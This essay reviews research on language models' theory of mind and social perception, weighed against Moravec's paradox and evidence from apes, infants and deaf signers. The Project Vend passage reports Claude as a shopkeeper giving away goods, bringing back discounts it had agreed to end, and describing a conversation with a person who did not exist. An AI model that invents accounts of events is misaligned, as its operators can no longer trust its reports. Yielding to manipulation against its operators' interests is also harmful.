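Models now pass most of the tests they used to fail, including the one with the transparent bag and the misleading label, but two failures remain. In one of the new stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Adu comes back into the room, and the question is where he will look for the flower. The expected answer is the suitcase, where he can see it. No model got this right. In the summary of its reasoning, Claude called the story a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because the answer is obvious only to someone who pictures the room.

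It may not be obvious even then. In the new story, Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, but the story leaves out a sentence from Ullman's version in which the character looks around the room. A person who comes home wanting his flower might well walk straight to the chest. Nobody tested people on the new stories, and people had failed on half of the earlier changes. Two such stories are weak evidence that a model cannot follow beliefs, though they show that these four models tend to give the textbook answer to anything resembling the textbook story.

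Results from a 2025 paper by Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues, cited by de Haan and colleagues, are better evidence for this tendency. One of the tests uses reworded stories in the style of Sally and Anne. In some, a character has a false belief about where an object is, and in others the character is right. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, answered every false-belief question correctly but only 36% of the true-belief ones. GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, got 39% of the false-belief questions right and 81% of the true-belief ones. If the test had included only false beliefs, o1-preview would have had a perfect score. Like Llama 2 with the faux pas stories, it seems to have answered too readily that somebody was mistaken.

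Reasoning still helped Claude, which scored 71% on the new versions of Ullman's stories with reasoning and 50% without. In one story, Jake puts toys in a box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake would believe his own false label, but corrected itself as soon as it was asked why. De Haan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model could already solve the problem but did not reliably find the solution. They suggest that reasoning made an existing ability more reliable without adding a new one. This is only a hypothesis, because Claude has had the extra training even when its reasoning is switched off.

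Newer and stronger models than these four are in use, and some may pass the two remaining stories. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes frontier models as matching people on many theory-of-mind tests while remaining brittle to simple changes in the tests.

### From knowing a belief to using it

In everyday life, people use what they know about others to predict what they will do and decide how to treat them, rather than to answer questions such as where Sally thinks the marble is. *SimpleToM* (2024) tests these abilities separately with a large set of short everyday stories, each about someone who lacks a piece of information.

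In an invented example, a man fastens his bicycle with a lock whose catch has broken on the inside. Does he know the lock is broken? Will he go into the shop or stay with the bicycle? Was it careless of him to leave it there? Anyone who answers the first question correctly should find the other two easy, because a man who thinks his lock works has no reason to stay and has done nothing careless. The researchers found a "jarring gap" between how well the leading models of the time stated what people knew and how well they used it to predict or judge behaviour. The models also did much better with some kinds of everyday situation than with others.

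GPT-4 had already shown the same weakness in a 2023 study that Hu and colleagues cite. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 could follow characters' beliefs but struggled to use them to decide what to do. This is a more serious limitation than the trouble with transparent bags, because an assistant that can infer that its user hasn't heard some bad news, but writes to him as if he had, is no better socially than one that can't infer it.

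Conversations also require a model to keep track of what each person knows. FANToM, introduced by Kim and colleagues in 2023, tests this with conversations in which some characters lack information that others have, followed by questions about who knows or believes what. A model gets credit for a set of questions about a conversation only if it answers all of them correctly. On the strictest measure, the reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 got 44% and 38% of the sets right, while GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3, which are not reasoning models, got 11%, 2% and 0%. Marking each question separately would give higher scores. A model that got each question right 90% of the time would get a whole set of ten right only about a third of the time. The strict rule still makes sense for some purposes, since forgetting just once who knows about a surprise party can spoil it.

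The models also seem to be worse at working out what people want than what they believe. Another test describes what someone does at home and asks about the person's beliefs and goals. On the written version, o1-preview answered 96% of the belief questions correctly but only 51% of the goal questions, and DeepSeek's R1 got 74% and 25%. False-belief tasks can't reveal this weakness, since they usually tell the reader what everyone is looking for.

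Tests of emotional intelligence come closer to what people use chatbots for. In 2025 Katja Schlegel and colleagues had six models take five such tests ten times each. The models averaged 81% and people 56%, according to *Can large language models reproduce humans’ perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?*, which reviews the result. The human average comes from the studies that first validated the tests, so the people were not a matched sample. Still, a matched sample is unlikely to reverse a gap as large as 25 percentage points.

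A model that scores high on these tests can reason about the emotions in a described situation, and about how to regulate them, in the way the tests' designers consider accurate. But each question already identifies the moment that matters and makes clear that it is about feelings, so a high score doesn't show that the model would notice, halfway through a request for help with a spreadsheet, that the person asking is upset. A right answer also doesn't show that the model would behave accordingly, and the SimpleToM results give some reason to doubt that it would.

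### Memorised answers and unsuitable tests

The classic test stories are on the internet, so they are very probably in the text that models learn from. Every test that Strachan and colleagues used was publicly available, except the irony test. A model might therefore pass by repeating an answer from its training text.

Researchers have several times written new questions so that models can't rely on memorised answers. GPT-4's scores did not fall significantly on any of the tests when Strachan and colleagues used new items. GPT-3.5 did worse on the new faux pas stories, but it had done so badly on the old ones that memory can't have helped it much. In 2024, Zhuang Chen and colleagues wrote a whole set of tests from scratch. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people on all of the tasks, but the larger models still tended to score well above chance.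 Memorised wording may have inflated some of the published scores, but it can't explain most of the performance.

Memorised plots are harder to rule out. A new story about a flower and a suitcase has the same structure as the old one about a marble and a box, and a model that has seen thousands of such stories could learn the pattern without learning anything about minds. Claude's remark about a classic false-belief task is what we would expect if models did this at least some of the time. But a learned pattern does not explain how GPT-4 could tell apart three versions of the same awkward remark, or why it did so much better when the story was amended so that Anna recognised what was in the container. The amended story was no closer to the published ones than the version GPT-4 had failed.

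Hu and colleagues also worry about "training away". Companies keep updating their models, and a published failure can become training material for the next update. They compare this to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a table. Each time it gets a product wrong, someone adds the correct answer to the table, so it makes fewer mistakes without ever learning to multiply. Outsiders can't tell whether this has happened to a model that only its owner can inspect, so Hu and colleagues recommend testing openly available models that nobody can change between tests. Ullman anticipated the problem in 2023 and apologised in a footnote for probably spoiling his own stories for later researchers.

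Tests can also make models look worse than they are. Hu and colleagues describe a story about a hard drive that contains audio files but is "confusingly" labeled as containing video. An engineer's boss tells her what is really on the drive. The correct answer is that she believes her boss, but the word "confusingly" leads readers to expect that a character will be confused. A model that has learned to look for a writer's reasons for choosing a word may answer wrongly because it is good at pragmatics. Harder tests also tend to be longer, with more characters and physical detail, so a failure may have little to do with understanding minds. Hu and colleagues therefore want test designers to state what a task requires besides social understanding, and to try it on people before assuming that everyone would pass.

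These complaints stem from a disagreement about whether a system has theory of mind if it gives the answers that people give, or only if it also reaches them in the way that people do. Hu and colleagues think that most of the favourable evidence relies on the first definition and most of the unfavourable evidence on the second, so both sides can be right about their own results. They prefer the second definition, and explain why using an old test of self-recognition in which an animal sees itself in a mirror with a red dot on its forehead. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but nobody would think the test any less valid for chimpanzees. The same reasoning resolves Kosinski's dilemma, because a test can be valid for children and still show little about a machine that works differently.

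Alan Turing's 1950 proposal, to ask whether a machine can pass for a person in typed conversation, has the same problem. Its advantage over a fixed set of stories is that nobody can memorise the answers in advance, since a conversation can go anywhere. But the test measures whether the judges are convinced, and a pose like Eugene Goostman's can convince some of them. Ullman adds that people care about where words come from as well as what they say. Ignoring a recording that wishes you a nice day isn't rude, as it would be if a person said it.

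People can easily hold machines to a higher standard than they would meet themselves. Van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025) point out in *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* that much human social behaviour involves little thought about other minds. When a colleague in a hot office asks someone to open a window, that person normally does it out of habit. Machines can also do well by habit. A program trained on records of people playing Coloured Trails, a negotiation game, did about as well as one that explicitly reasons about what the other player is thinking. If most everyday dealings follow familiar patterns, a machine that has learned enough of them will be socially competent most of the time, whether or not it has a theory of mind.

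Moravec's forecast was about what machines would be able to do, so the models' answers matter more for judging it than how they reach them. By that standard, language models matched ordinary people on most written tests of social understanding in 2023 and 2024, a quarter of a century before his deadline. How they reach their answers matters more for guessing where they will fail. In van der Meulen and colleagues' example of the hot office, the helpful man notices on his way to the window that his colleague is sitting closer to it. He stops acting out of habit and wonders why she asked him. The models that expected Adu to look on the chest had a similar cue, a flower in plain view, but still gave the usual answer.

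## Social skill that text does not record: faces, voices and long dealings

None of the tests so far required a model to look at or listen to anyone. The stories gave the relevant details in writing, such as Lisa's remark about the curtains. Moravec could still be right about live social perception. If the evolutionary-age argument holds for any social skill, it should hold for this one, which is presumably the oldest, since animals were reading each other's movements long before anyone could talk.

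As of 2026, the best models match people on questions about recorded clips, but they are worse than people at judging when to speak and much worse at reading movement alone.

### Three-second clips and moving dots

In the broadest comparison, *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (2025), Garcia, McMahon and colleagues tested more than 350 models on 250 three-second videos of people. Human viewers had rated each video on eight scales: how large the scene was, how close together the people were, how much they faced each other, whether they were acting on an object, whether they were acting jointly, whether they were communicating, how pleasant the mood was and how intense it was.

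Garcia and colleagues took the numbers that each model computes internally when it processes a clip, rather than asking it questions. They used 200 of the clips to fit a formula that predicts the human ratings from those numbers, then tested it on the other 50. A perfect model's predictions would match the ratings as closely as people's ratings match each other.

Image models did best on the three spatial scales. On the other five, which concern actions, communication and mood, the best model was always a language model given only one-sentence descriptions written by people who had watched the video. Most language models still fell short of the agreement between people, and the image and video models generally did worse.

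The people who wrote the descriptions had already done the perceiving. The comparison also favors the language models because the writers were told to describe "actions and interactions". It is also dated, since most of the 350 models were image models, only eight were video models, and none was a chatbot of the kind people use now.

Other tests show only movement. *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* (2025) used displays in which two interacting people appear as just dots that move with their bodies. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 50% and Claude Opus 4.1 29%, while two human participants averaged about 96%. Two participants are a tiny sample, but these displays are evidently easy for someone with ordinary eyesight.

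Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, had nine recent models describe silent cartoons from psychology in which one triangle coaxes, mocks or tricks another. On a scale from 0 to 5 for how much intention the descriptions attributed to the triangles, the models averaged 2.3, and typical adults in an earlier study averaged 4.3. Four of the models also received the frames in reverse order, and their average score hardly changed, so they apparently made little use of the order of events. Without that order, it is hard to tell coaxing from chasing away. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the models received sixteen stills from each cartoon and AI judges scored their answers.

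### The view from the other side of the table

Psychologists distinguish two levels of seeing things from someone else's position. Level 1 is knowing whether the other person can see something, and level 2 is knowing how it looks to them. Suppose a woman sits opposite a man and reads the number 81 on a card lying on the table between them. She needs only level 1 to know that he can see the card too, but she needs level 2 to work out that he reads 18.

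Luo, Li and Deng (2025), in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, describe an apparent case of Moravec's paradox. GPT-4o did nearly as well as people at understanding intentions, which children master no earlier than six or seven, but it failed at level-2 perspective-taking, which they say children master as early as 36 months.

*Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the experiments behind this claim. It adapted a test by the psychologist Jean Piaget, who had children look at a model of three mountains and choose the photograph that showed what someone on another side could see. The adapted test used a few cans and a doll. All 37 vision language models tested beat chance at reading intentions from pictures of social situations, but none did at saying what the doll saw. They scored below chance on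 that task, which suggests that they were describing their own view rather than guessing.

Gao and colleagues report that children reliably pass the three-mountains test at seven or eight, so the figure of 36 months must come from easier tests. A model that fails the version with cans therefore fails at something children learn slightly later than they learn to understand intentions, which removes much of the apparent reversal. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that the pictures of social situations may resemble the models' training data more than cans and a doll do.

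The failure is real, though. In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed 103 models a card with characters such as 81 on it and a toy monkey on the far side, and asked what the monkey saw. The models averaged 9% correct, below the 25% expected from guessing, and about three quarters of all answers gave the camera's view instead.

Wang and colleagues then tested the parts of the task separately on 24 of the models. The models recognized that the monkey's view differed from their own 90% of the time. They were right only 26% of the time when asked to rotate the characters with no monkey involved, and 10% of the time on the full task. Models that were better at rotation tended to do better on the full task, but those that were better at recognizing that views differ did not. The difficulty was therefore in the geometry rather than the social part of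 the problem. Oddly, the researchers describe the card as standing upright with the monkey behind it, which means the monkey would see the blank back, but their answers are correct for a card lying flat.

Reasoning models still make mistakes about what another person sees. In *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed OpenAI models a person from above with a symbol on the floor, and varied the direction the person faced. o4-mini correctly identified the symbol the person saw 45% of the time when its view and the person's were nearly the same, 57% when they were nearly opposite, and only about 30% in between. Prunty and colleagues suspect that the model uses a shortcut, such as turning a 6 into a 9 whenever the person faces the other way, which works when the views differ by 180 degrees but not by 90.

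In another of their tests, a director gives instructions from behind a set of shelves, some of which have backs that block the director's view. The models did better overall when a text diagram replaced the picture, but they still made similar mistakes, so trouble reading the picture is only part of the problem.

Zhang and colleagues used a simpler director test. The model sees three blocks, but a partition hides the largest from the director. If the director asks for the largest block, he must mean the medium one. The table shows how many of twelve scenes each model got right when it answered without writing out its reasoning.

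| Model | Which blocks can the director see? | Which block should be moved? | Which block, if first asked what he can see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

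Most of these models could identify fairly well what the director saw but didn't use this when choosing a block. Similarly, models in the written tests stated what someone knew and then failed to use it. People make this mistake too. In an earlier study with real objects, adults reached for the one the director couldn't see 24% of the time, and six-year-olds did so 52% of the time.

The instructions may also have misled the models. *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (2026) questions the usual reading of such results and notes that its prompt explains only when the director can see a block. Unlike the human version of the task, the prompt doesn't say what he knows or which blocks his words refer to. A model could reasonably take "the largest block" to mean the largest of all the blocks, including those he can't see. This would explain why asking about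 his view helped so much, but not why it had no effect on GPT-5.4.

### Faces, voices and the moment to speak

*Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset* (2025) also tested models on longer recordings with speech. The models had to judge how well a robot behaved in conversations with people. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, got only 32% right.

Newer models do much better on a newer test. In *PsycheMME*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models 1,000 questions about 630 recorded episodes. The questions covered what people were doing, feeling and needing, and how someone should respond. Models that can process video and sound directly received both, and the others received still frames and a transcript. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 85.7%, and five people who answered a sample of 300 questions scored 84.8%.

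The overall gap has closed on this kind of test, but the result is easy to overinterpret because many of the questions can be answered without watching the video. Someone with good written social skill can often guess which of several responses is the kind one. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 64% from the questions alone and 77% with the frames and transcript.

Models still do worse than people at timing, which here means judging whether to respond, wait, listen or stay out of it. The best model got 67% of these questions right and people got 79%. An AI judge also checked the reasons that all 17 models gave for their answers. It found that the recording did not properly support the reasons in half of the correct timing answers, compared with 8% of the other correct multiple-choice answers.

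Emotion is harder to assess. In Garcia and colleagues' study, models that saw the clips were worse at predicting the intensity of the mood than language models that read about the clips. On *PsycheMME*, the leading models do well on questions about people's states of mind, but Hu, Dong and colleagues do not score faces and voices separately. A transcript of someone saying "fine" in a flat tone leaves out the tone, so a good score from a model that reads transcripts is no evidence that it can hear emotion.

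A recorded clip also lets the model take its time. In 2009, Tanya Stivers and colleagues found that speakers of ten languages left an average of about a fifth of a second between turns. This is too short to plan a sentence, so listeners must predict when the speaker will finish and prepare a reply while still listening. Machines can now come close to this speed. OpenAI announced in 2024 that GPT-4o answered speech in about a third of a second on average. But a program that replies that quickly after every silence will interrupt anyone who pauses to find a word. Hu, Dong and colleagues did not test live interaction, so their results don't show whether the best models would wait when they should.

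### Dealings that last for weeks

A shopkeeper or a colleague has to remember people from one day to the next and notice when someone is taking advantage. Models can remember people if they are given the right history. On 40 *PsycheMME* questions that depend on earlier exchanges, Qwen3.5-9B scored 43% without the history and 83% with it. With someone else's history, it scored hardly better than with none.

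In Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in early 2025. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by text message, and the shop lost money. According to Anthropic's report that June, staff talked Claude into handing out discount codes, and it gave some goods away. When an employee asked why it offered a staff discount when almost all of its customers were staff, it agreed that this made little sense and said it would end discounts, but it was offering them again within days. It also described a conversation about restocking with a woman at Andon Labs who did not exist.

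Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. With newer models, a customer database and stricter procedures, the shop mostly stopped losing money. Another AI, acting as chief executive, was supposed to restrain the shopkeeper, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both AIs also supported signing a contract for a large quantity of onions at a price fixed in advance, until an employee pointed out that US law bans onion futures.

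The customers worked for an AI company and enjoyed trying to fool the shopkeeper, so this was a harder test than an ordinary shop. No person ran the same shop for comparison, but a human shopkeeper who had just recognized the problem with a discount would be unlikely to bring it back the same week.

These failures don't fit the evolutionary-age argument very well. Claude dealt with its customers in writing, where language models are at their best, and could not see or hear them. A simpler explanation is that companies train chatbots to be helpful, which makes them too accommodating as shopkeepers. Records of whole working relationships are also much rarer than records of single conversations. Better tools fixed some of the problems, which suggests that the shop's bookkeeping was partly to blame.

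### Old skills or scarce records

The weaknesses in live perception could exist because these skills are old and therefore hard, as Moravec would argue, or because they have left few records a machine can learn from. The two explanations are difficult to separate because people use most old skills without thinking and rarely write down what they do that way, so both predict poor performance.

Plenty of video exists, but it seldom comes with a description of what the people in it felt or why one of them kept quiet. Garcia and colleagues say that video collections are smaller and less varied than image collections. Researchers are adding labels slowly. *A Large-Scale Study of Social Scene Judgments* (Garcia and Isik, 2025) gathered more than 56,000 human judgements, but they cover only 250 clips totalling twelve and a half minutes.

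Several results favour the second explanation:

- Models fail at reading numbers upside down, and writing is only a few thousand years old. The age of reading can't explain this, though the ability to rotate images in the mind may be much older.

- Level 1 is presumably older than level 2, since children acquire it earlier and adults do it with little effort. The models in Prunty and colleagues' study generally found it easier, whereas the evolutionary-age argument would predict the reverse.

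- A little suitable information helps a lot. *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (2025) reports that most vision models came closer to human social judgements when given simple measurements of how bodies are placed in space. Hu, Dong and colleagues trained a small model on 3,657 examples and raised its score from 48% to 73%, although some of this may come from learning the format of the test.

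Timing was an exception. The same training lowered the small model's score on timing questions from 40% to 32%, and a further round of practice raised it only to 35%. The model received no sound, only a transcript and at most 64 still frames, and one frame a second is too few to show a pause of a fifth of a second. More examples of this kind would not supply the missing information, so the low scores may not mean that timing is hard in the way Moravec thought.

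Gao and colleagues' finding that larger models were no better at perspective-taking also looks like support for Moravec. They suggested that current designs may be unable to learn it. Luo and colleagues disagree, blaming a lack of basic knowledge about objects, space and people, which they propose to supply with artificially generated training examples. This method suits perspective-taking well, because a computer can draw a scene from any position and label it with the right answer. If Luo and colleagues are right, the failures with cans and cards should disappear soon after a company decides to train on such pictures.

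Moravec has a stronger case if the old skill is seeing in general. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), people averaged 96% on visual puzzles that include counting connected shapes, while GPT-5.5 scored 11% and Claude Fable 5 under 4%. Since these puzzles have nothing to do with other people, models may misread social scenes mainly because they see poorly, and they may understand people adequately when the scene is described to them. Garcia and colleagues' language models, which did best from written descriptions, fit this account.

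An experiment on timing could help show whether a skill's evolutionary age or the supply of records better predicts how well models learn it. Recordings of conversation already show who spoke next and when, so researchers would not have to label them by hand. They could train a model on growing amounts of these recordings, with full sound and video, and test how well it predicts the next speaker and the moment they begin. They could train an identical model on equal amounts of orchestra film to predict when the players come in after the conductor's signal. Both skills depend on reading small movements quickly, but conducting is only a few centuries old.

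If the conversation model needed far more recordings to reach human accuracy, that would be some evidence that age is the reason. If the two models improved at about the same rate, scarce records would be the better explanation. The test isn't perfect, since musicians follow a conductor using eyes and ears that evolved long ago, and one of the two tasks may be more complicated. It would still be more informative than another test that finds models bad at something both old and unrecorded.

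## Why the age of a skill is a weak guide to its difficulty

The evolutionary-age argument depends on claims about people as well as machines, and there is already a good deal of evidence about people. Anyone who applies the argument to social skill has to decide how old the skill is. They also have to assume that natural selection kept improving it for most of that time, and that a machine can match it only by doing what the brain does.

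### How old theory of mind is

Animals have lived together for hundreds of millions of years, but theory of mind, or mind-reading, may be much younger. The written social tests that language models do well on are mostly tests of theory of mind. Some psychologists think people inherited it from ancestors they share with the apes, and others think each generation teaches it to the next.

The best evidence that the ability to anticipate actions based on false beliefs is old comes from *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, 2016), in which 40 bonobos, chimpanzees and orangutans watched a film. In the opening scenes, someone dressed as King Kong attacks a man and hides in one of two haystacks, and the man hits that haystack with a stick. In the test scene, the man again sees King Kong hide, but he goes indoors to fetch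 the stick, and King Kong runs away before he returns. As the man walks back towards a point between the haystacks, an eye tracker records which one the ape looks at first. Both are empty, so an ape that considers only where King Kong is has no reason to prefer either.

Of the 30 apes that looked at a haystack, 20 looked first at the one where the man should have expected King Kong to be. In a second experiment, in which King Kong hid a stone under one of two boxes, 17 of 22 chose correctly. Twelve people who watched only the man's approach or reach could not tell which side he would choose, so his movements did not reveal the answer.

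The second result would be unlikely by chance, but the first was only a trend. When the researchers repeated the haystack experiment with the same animals, 19 looked at the right haystack and 12 at the wrong one, which could easily be luck. The two haystack runs were significant only when combined.

An ape might also succeed without understanding belief, by following a rule about behaviour, such as that people look for things where they last saw them. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019) tried to rule this out in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*. Some apes learned from their own experience that an unfamiliar screen was opaque, while others learned that they could see through a screen that looked the same from a distance. Both groups then watched a man go behind such a screen while an object was moved. Only the apes that had learned the screen was opaque expected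 him to search in the wrong place. The man behaved the same way in both cases, so a rule about his behaviour does not easily explain the difference.

If apes do track others' false beliefs, the ability probably goes back to the last ancestor they share with people, at least 13 to 18 million years ago. That makes it much older than arithmetic, but only about a twentieth of the age Moravec gave for walking on land.

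An ability that appears before children can talk would also be unlikely to come from teaching. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon showed 15-month-olds an actor whose toy moved while she was away. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks*, a later paper on the method, explains that the infants looked longer when she searched the toy's new location than when she searched where she had left it. If infants look longer at what surprises them, these infants expected her to act on her false belief.

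Later results have been mixed. Krupenye and colleagues modelled their analysis on a 2007 study in which Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra found that two-year-olds looked ahead to where a mistaken person would search. In *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018) could not reproduce this with 48 children or another 78. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) tried again with 160 toddlers, using the original films and working with two of the original researchers. Even when the toddlers did not have to consider a belief, only about half looked where the person was about to act. The test may therefore be too poor to show whether toddlers take beliefs into account.

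Baillargeon and many other researchers worked on a larger study of a simpler question. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people's eye movements distinguish someone who knows where something is from someone who doesn't. The eye movements of 703 adults made this distinction, but those of 521 toddlers did not.

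None of these studies repeated Onishi and Baillargeon's experiment, which measured surprise rather than anticipation, and some newer results are positive. Hirshkowitz and Rutherford (2021) found signs of belief-tracking in seven-month-old infants (*Longer looking to agent with false belief at 7 but not 6 months of age*). Apes and infants probably have some sensitivity to what others have seen, but the evidence is too inconsistent to date the ability that lets a person explain Sally's mistake.

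### Whether people teach each other to read minds

Cecilia Heyes and Chris Frith proposed in 2014 that children learn explicit mind-reading, the kind people can put into words, from adults, much as they learn to read print. Writing is only 5,000 to 6,000 years old, too recent for people to have evolved a special mechanism for it. Yet Heyes (2019), in *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, notes that readers have brain areas dedicated to print and that dyslexia is partly heritable. Psychologists had treated similar facts about mind-reading as evidence that it is inborn. Heyes also cites a study of five-year-old twins in which identical twins were no more alike in mind-reading than fraternal twins. If genes explained much of the difference between children, the identical twins should have been more alike.

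The strongest evidence for teaching comes from deaf people who had little access to language. Deaf children whose hearing parents do not sign often learn language several years late. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025) reports that such children are also late to understand false beliefs, even on tests that use as few words as possible. This suggests that they need language to develop the understanding itself, not just to follow the experimenter's question.

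In Nicaragua, deaf schoolchildren created a new sign language within living memory. The first children learned it when it had very few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing, and later children learned a richer version. Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, compared the two groups as adults. According to Scientific American, the signers saw pictures of two boys putting a toy under a bed and one boy moving it after the other left, then chose the picture that completed the story. The first group was less likely to pass, although its members were about ten years older. If people worked out theory of mind by watching others and reflecting, the extra ten years should have helped.

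Some deaf adults have never learned a conventional language and communicate through gestures they developed at home. Gagne, Goico and colleagues (2018) found that such adults, with more than 25 years of life experience, could work out what another person sees but had only a limited understanding of false beliefs (*False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not*). Gagne and Coppola (2017) likewise conclude that watching other people interact does not make up for a lack of language (*Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*).

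This evidence has gaps. The Transmitter notes that nobody checked the Nicaraguan adults' eye movements, which might have shown an understanding that their answers did not. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (2025) describes a study in which the age at which young deaf adults learned to sign did not predict how well they handled harder problems, such as double bluffs. That study also had problems, including a test that probably depended on written language.

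A good objection in principle also comes from Strickland and Jacob, who argue in *Why reading minds is not like reading words* that a child can't learn from a teacher without first recognising that the teacher means to convey something, which already requires some mind-reading. They add that healthy adults in every known culture can attribute beliefs and desires, whereas many cultures have had no writing. In a reply below their article, Heyes denies that adults give anything like formal lessons in mind-reading. She thinks they teach by talking about what people think and want, and that children can learn a good deal from this before they understand that anyone is teaching them.

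Both sides could be partly right. Frith thinks that infants have a simple early system for tracking minds and acquire an explicit one later, although Heyes doubts that the early system deals with minds at all. Moravec's best defence is that only the early system is old. This would fit the facts about language models fairly well, since the tests they pass measure the explicit system. But then he should not have placed all of social interaction among the hardest skills for machines. If the explicit system is also old, his forecast for it followed from his theory, and the models' success counts against the theory itself.

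### Age and optimisation pressure

The age of a skill matters to Moravec only because natural selection has had longer to work on it. What he needs to know is the optimisation pressure, which is how strongly selection has rewarded doing the skill better, and a skill can be old without having faced much of it. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, therefore names two conditions that a skill must meet before we should expect the brain to have an advantage over machines:

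1. The skill is old, so that selection has had time to improve it.

2. Doing it better is highly valuable for survival or reproduction.

Moravec had something like the second condition in mind when he wrote that people are strong in areas long important for survival. Erdil uses the example of communication to separate it from the first condition. Animals have communicated for a very long time, but computers exchange information much faster than people can. Erdil argues that an animal gains little from communicating well if the rest of its species communicates badly, so selection for the skill was weak until human culture took off.

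This seems plausible for sending complicated messages, but it does not carry over to reading other animals' intentions. A monkey that can tell whether a rival is about to attack has an advantage even if the rival is very bad at reading intentions. If this skill is old, it probably meets both of Erdil's conditions and should be hard for machines. That prediction fits the poor results on moving dots and silent cartoons much better than it fits the results on written stories.

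Erdil admits that both conditions are not enough, because there must also have been room for improvement. If selection found nearly the best possible design in ten million years, another three hundred million would add little. He thinks the weak performance of machines on some tasks suggests that evolution kept finding better designs, but he calls this inconclusive. It also risks circular reasoning, because someone who infers from a machine's failure that selection has heavily optimised a skill cannot then use that optimisation to explain the failure.

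Erdil suggests a way to measure how much evolution has optimised a skill without looking at how machines perform. He expects people to differ little in the traits that selection has optimised most. Genes do not give anyone a metabolism ten times as efficient as another person's, but he thinks they could easily make one mathematician ten times as productive as another. Erdil believes that controlling our muscles is harder than language, and that language is harder than chess. People tend to assume the reverse because they judge a task's difficulty by how far ahead the best performers are. By his rule, the further the best people are ahead of the median person after equal training, the sooner machines should take over the task.

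The rule that machines struggle most with skills nearly everyone has gives conflicting predictions for social skill. Nearly every adult can say where Sally will look for a marble that was moved while she was away, so false-belief tasks like this one should be among the last things machines manage. But language models did well on the standard ones in 2023. People differ far more in how well they can sell a car or calm an angry customer, so by the same rule machines should have learned those skills sooner.

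People may all do equally well at something because it is easy. Any adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, and natural selection is not the reason. Most people who have been to school can read a road sign, although reading is far too recent for selection to have improved it much. A small gap in ability between people is therefore weak evidence that a skill has a long evolutionary history, even if a long history does tend to produce small gaps.

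Researchers also disagree about how much people differ in mind-reading. *Explaining Human Mind-Reading*, an article from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, asks why mind-reading varies so much between cultures, and is so often wrong, if it is an inborn product of selection. By Erdil's rule, such variation would suggest that selection never optimised mind-reading very heavily. A supporter of Moravec can therefore conclude that selection did or did not optimise it heavily, depending on whether they look at the simplest tests or at everyday life.

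Erdil treats his rule as one signal among many, and some of his forecasts were sensible. In December 2024 he expected software engineering and the abstract parts of research to be automated before plumbing, car repair and surgery. But he based this only partly on evolution. He also expects machines to do well wherever they can train on much more data than a person sees in a lifetime, and he notes that programmers have written an enormous amount of code that machines can learn from.

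### What a genome can hold

In *Mind Children*, Moravec described a billion years of experience of the world as encoded in the older parts of the brain. Taken literally, this can't be right, because people inherit a genome rather than a finished brain, and the genome is too small. It consists of about 3 billion base pairs. Each can be one of four kinds, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome holds:

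3,000,000,000 base pairs × 2 bits = 6,000,000,000 bits = 750 megabytes

The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. If one byte is enough to record the strength of each, a full description would take:

100,000,000,000,000 synapses × 1 byte = 100,000,000 megabytes

The genome is therefore too small by a factor of about 130,000. Erdil gives its size as 400 megabytes, which is too low if each base pair holds two bits, but correcting it doesn't change the conclusion. The true gap is larger than either size implies, because the genome also has to encode the rest of the body.

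In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, Zador (2019) counts only the information needed to specify which cell each connection leads to, ignoring the connection's strength. With 100 billion cells to choose from, that takes about 37 bits per synapse, or 3,700 trillion bits in total, which is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

So the evolved genome can only contain rules for growing a brain and for changing it with experience, not the individual connections behind any skill. Erdil compares evolution to a search for the best way to design and train a network, and a person's life to the training itself.

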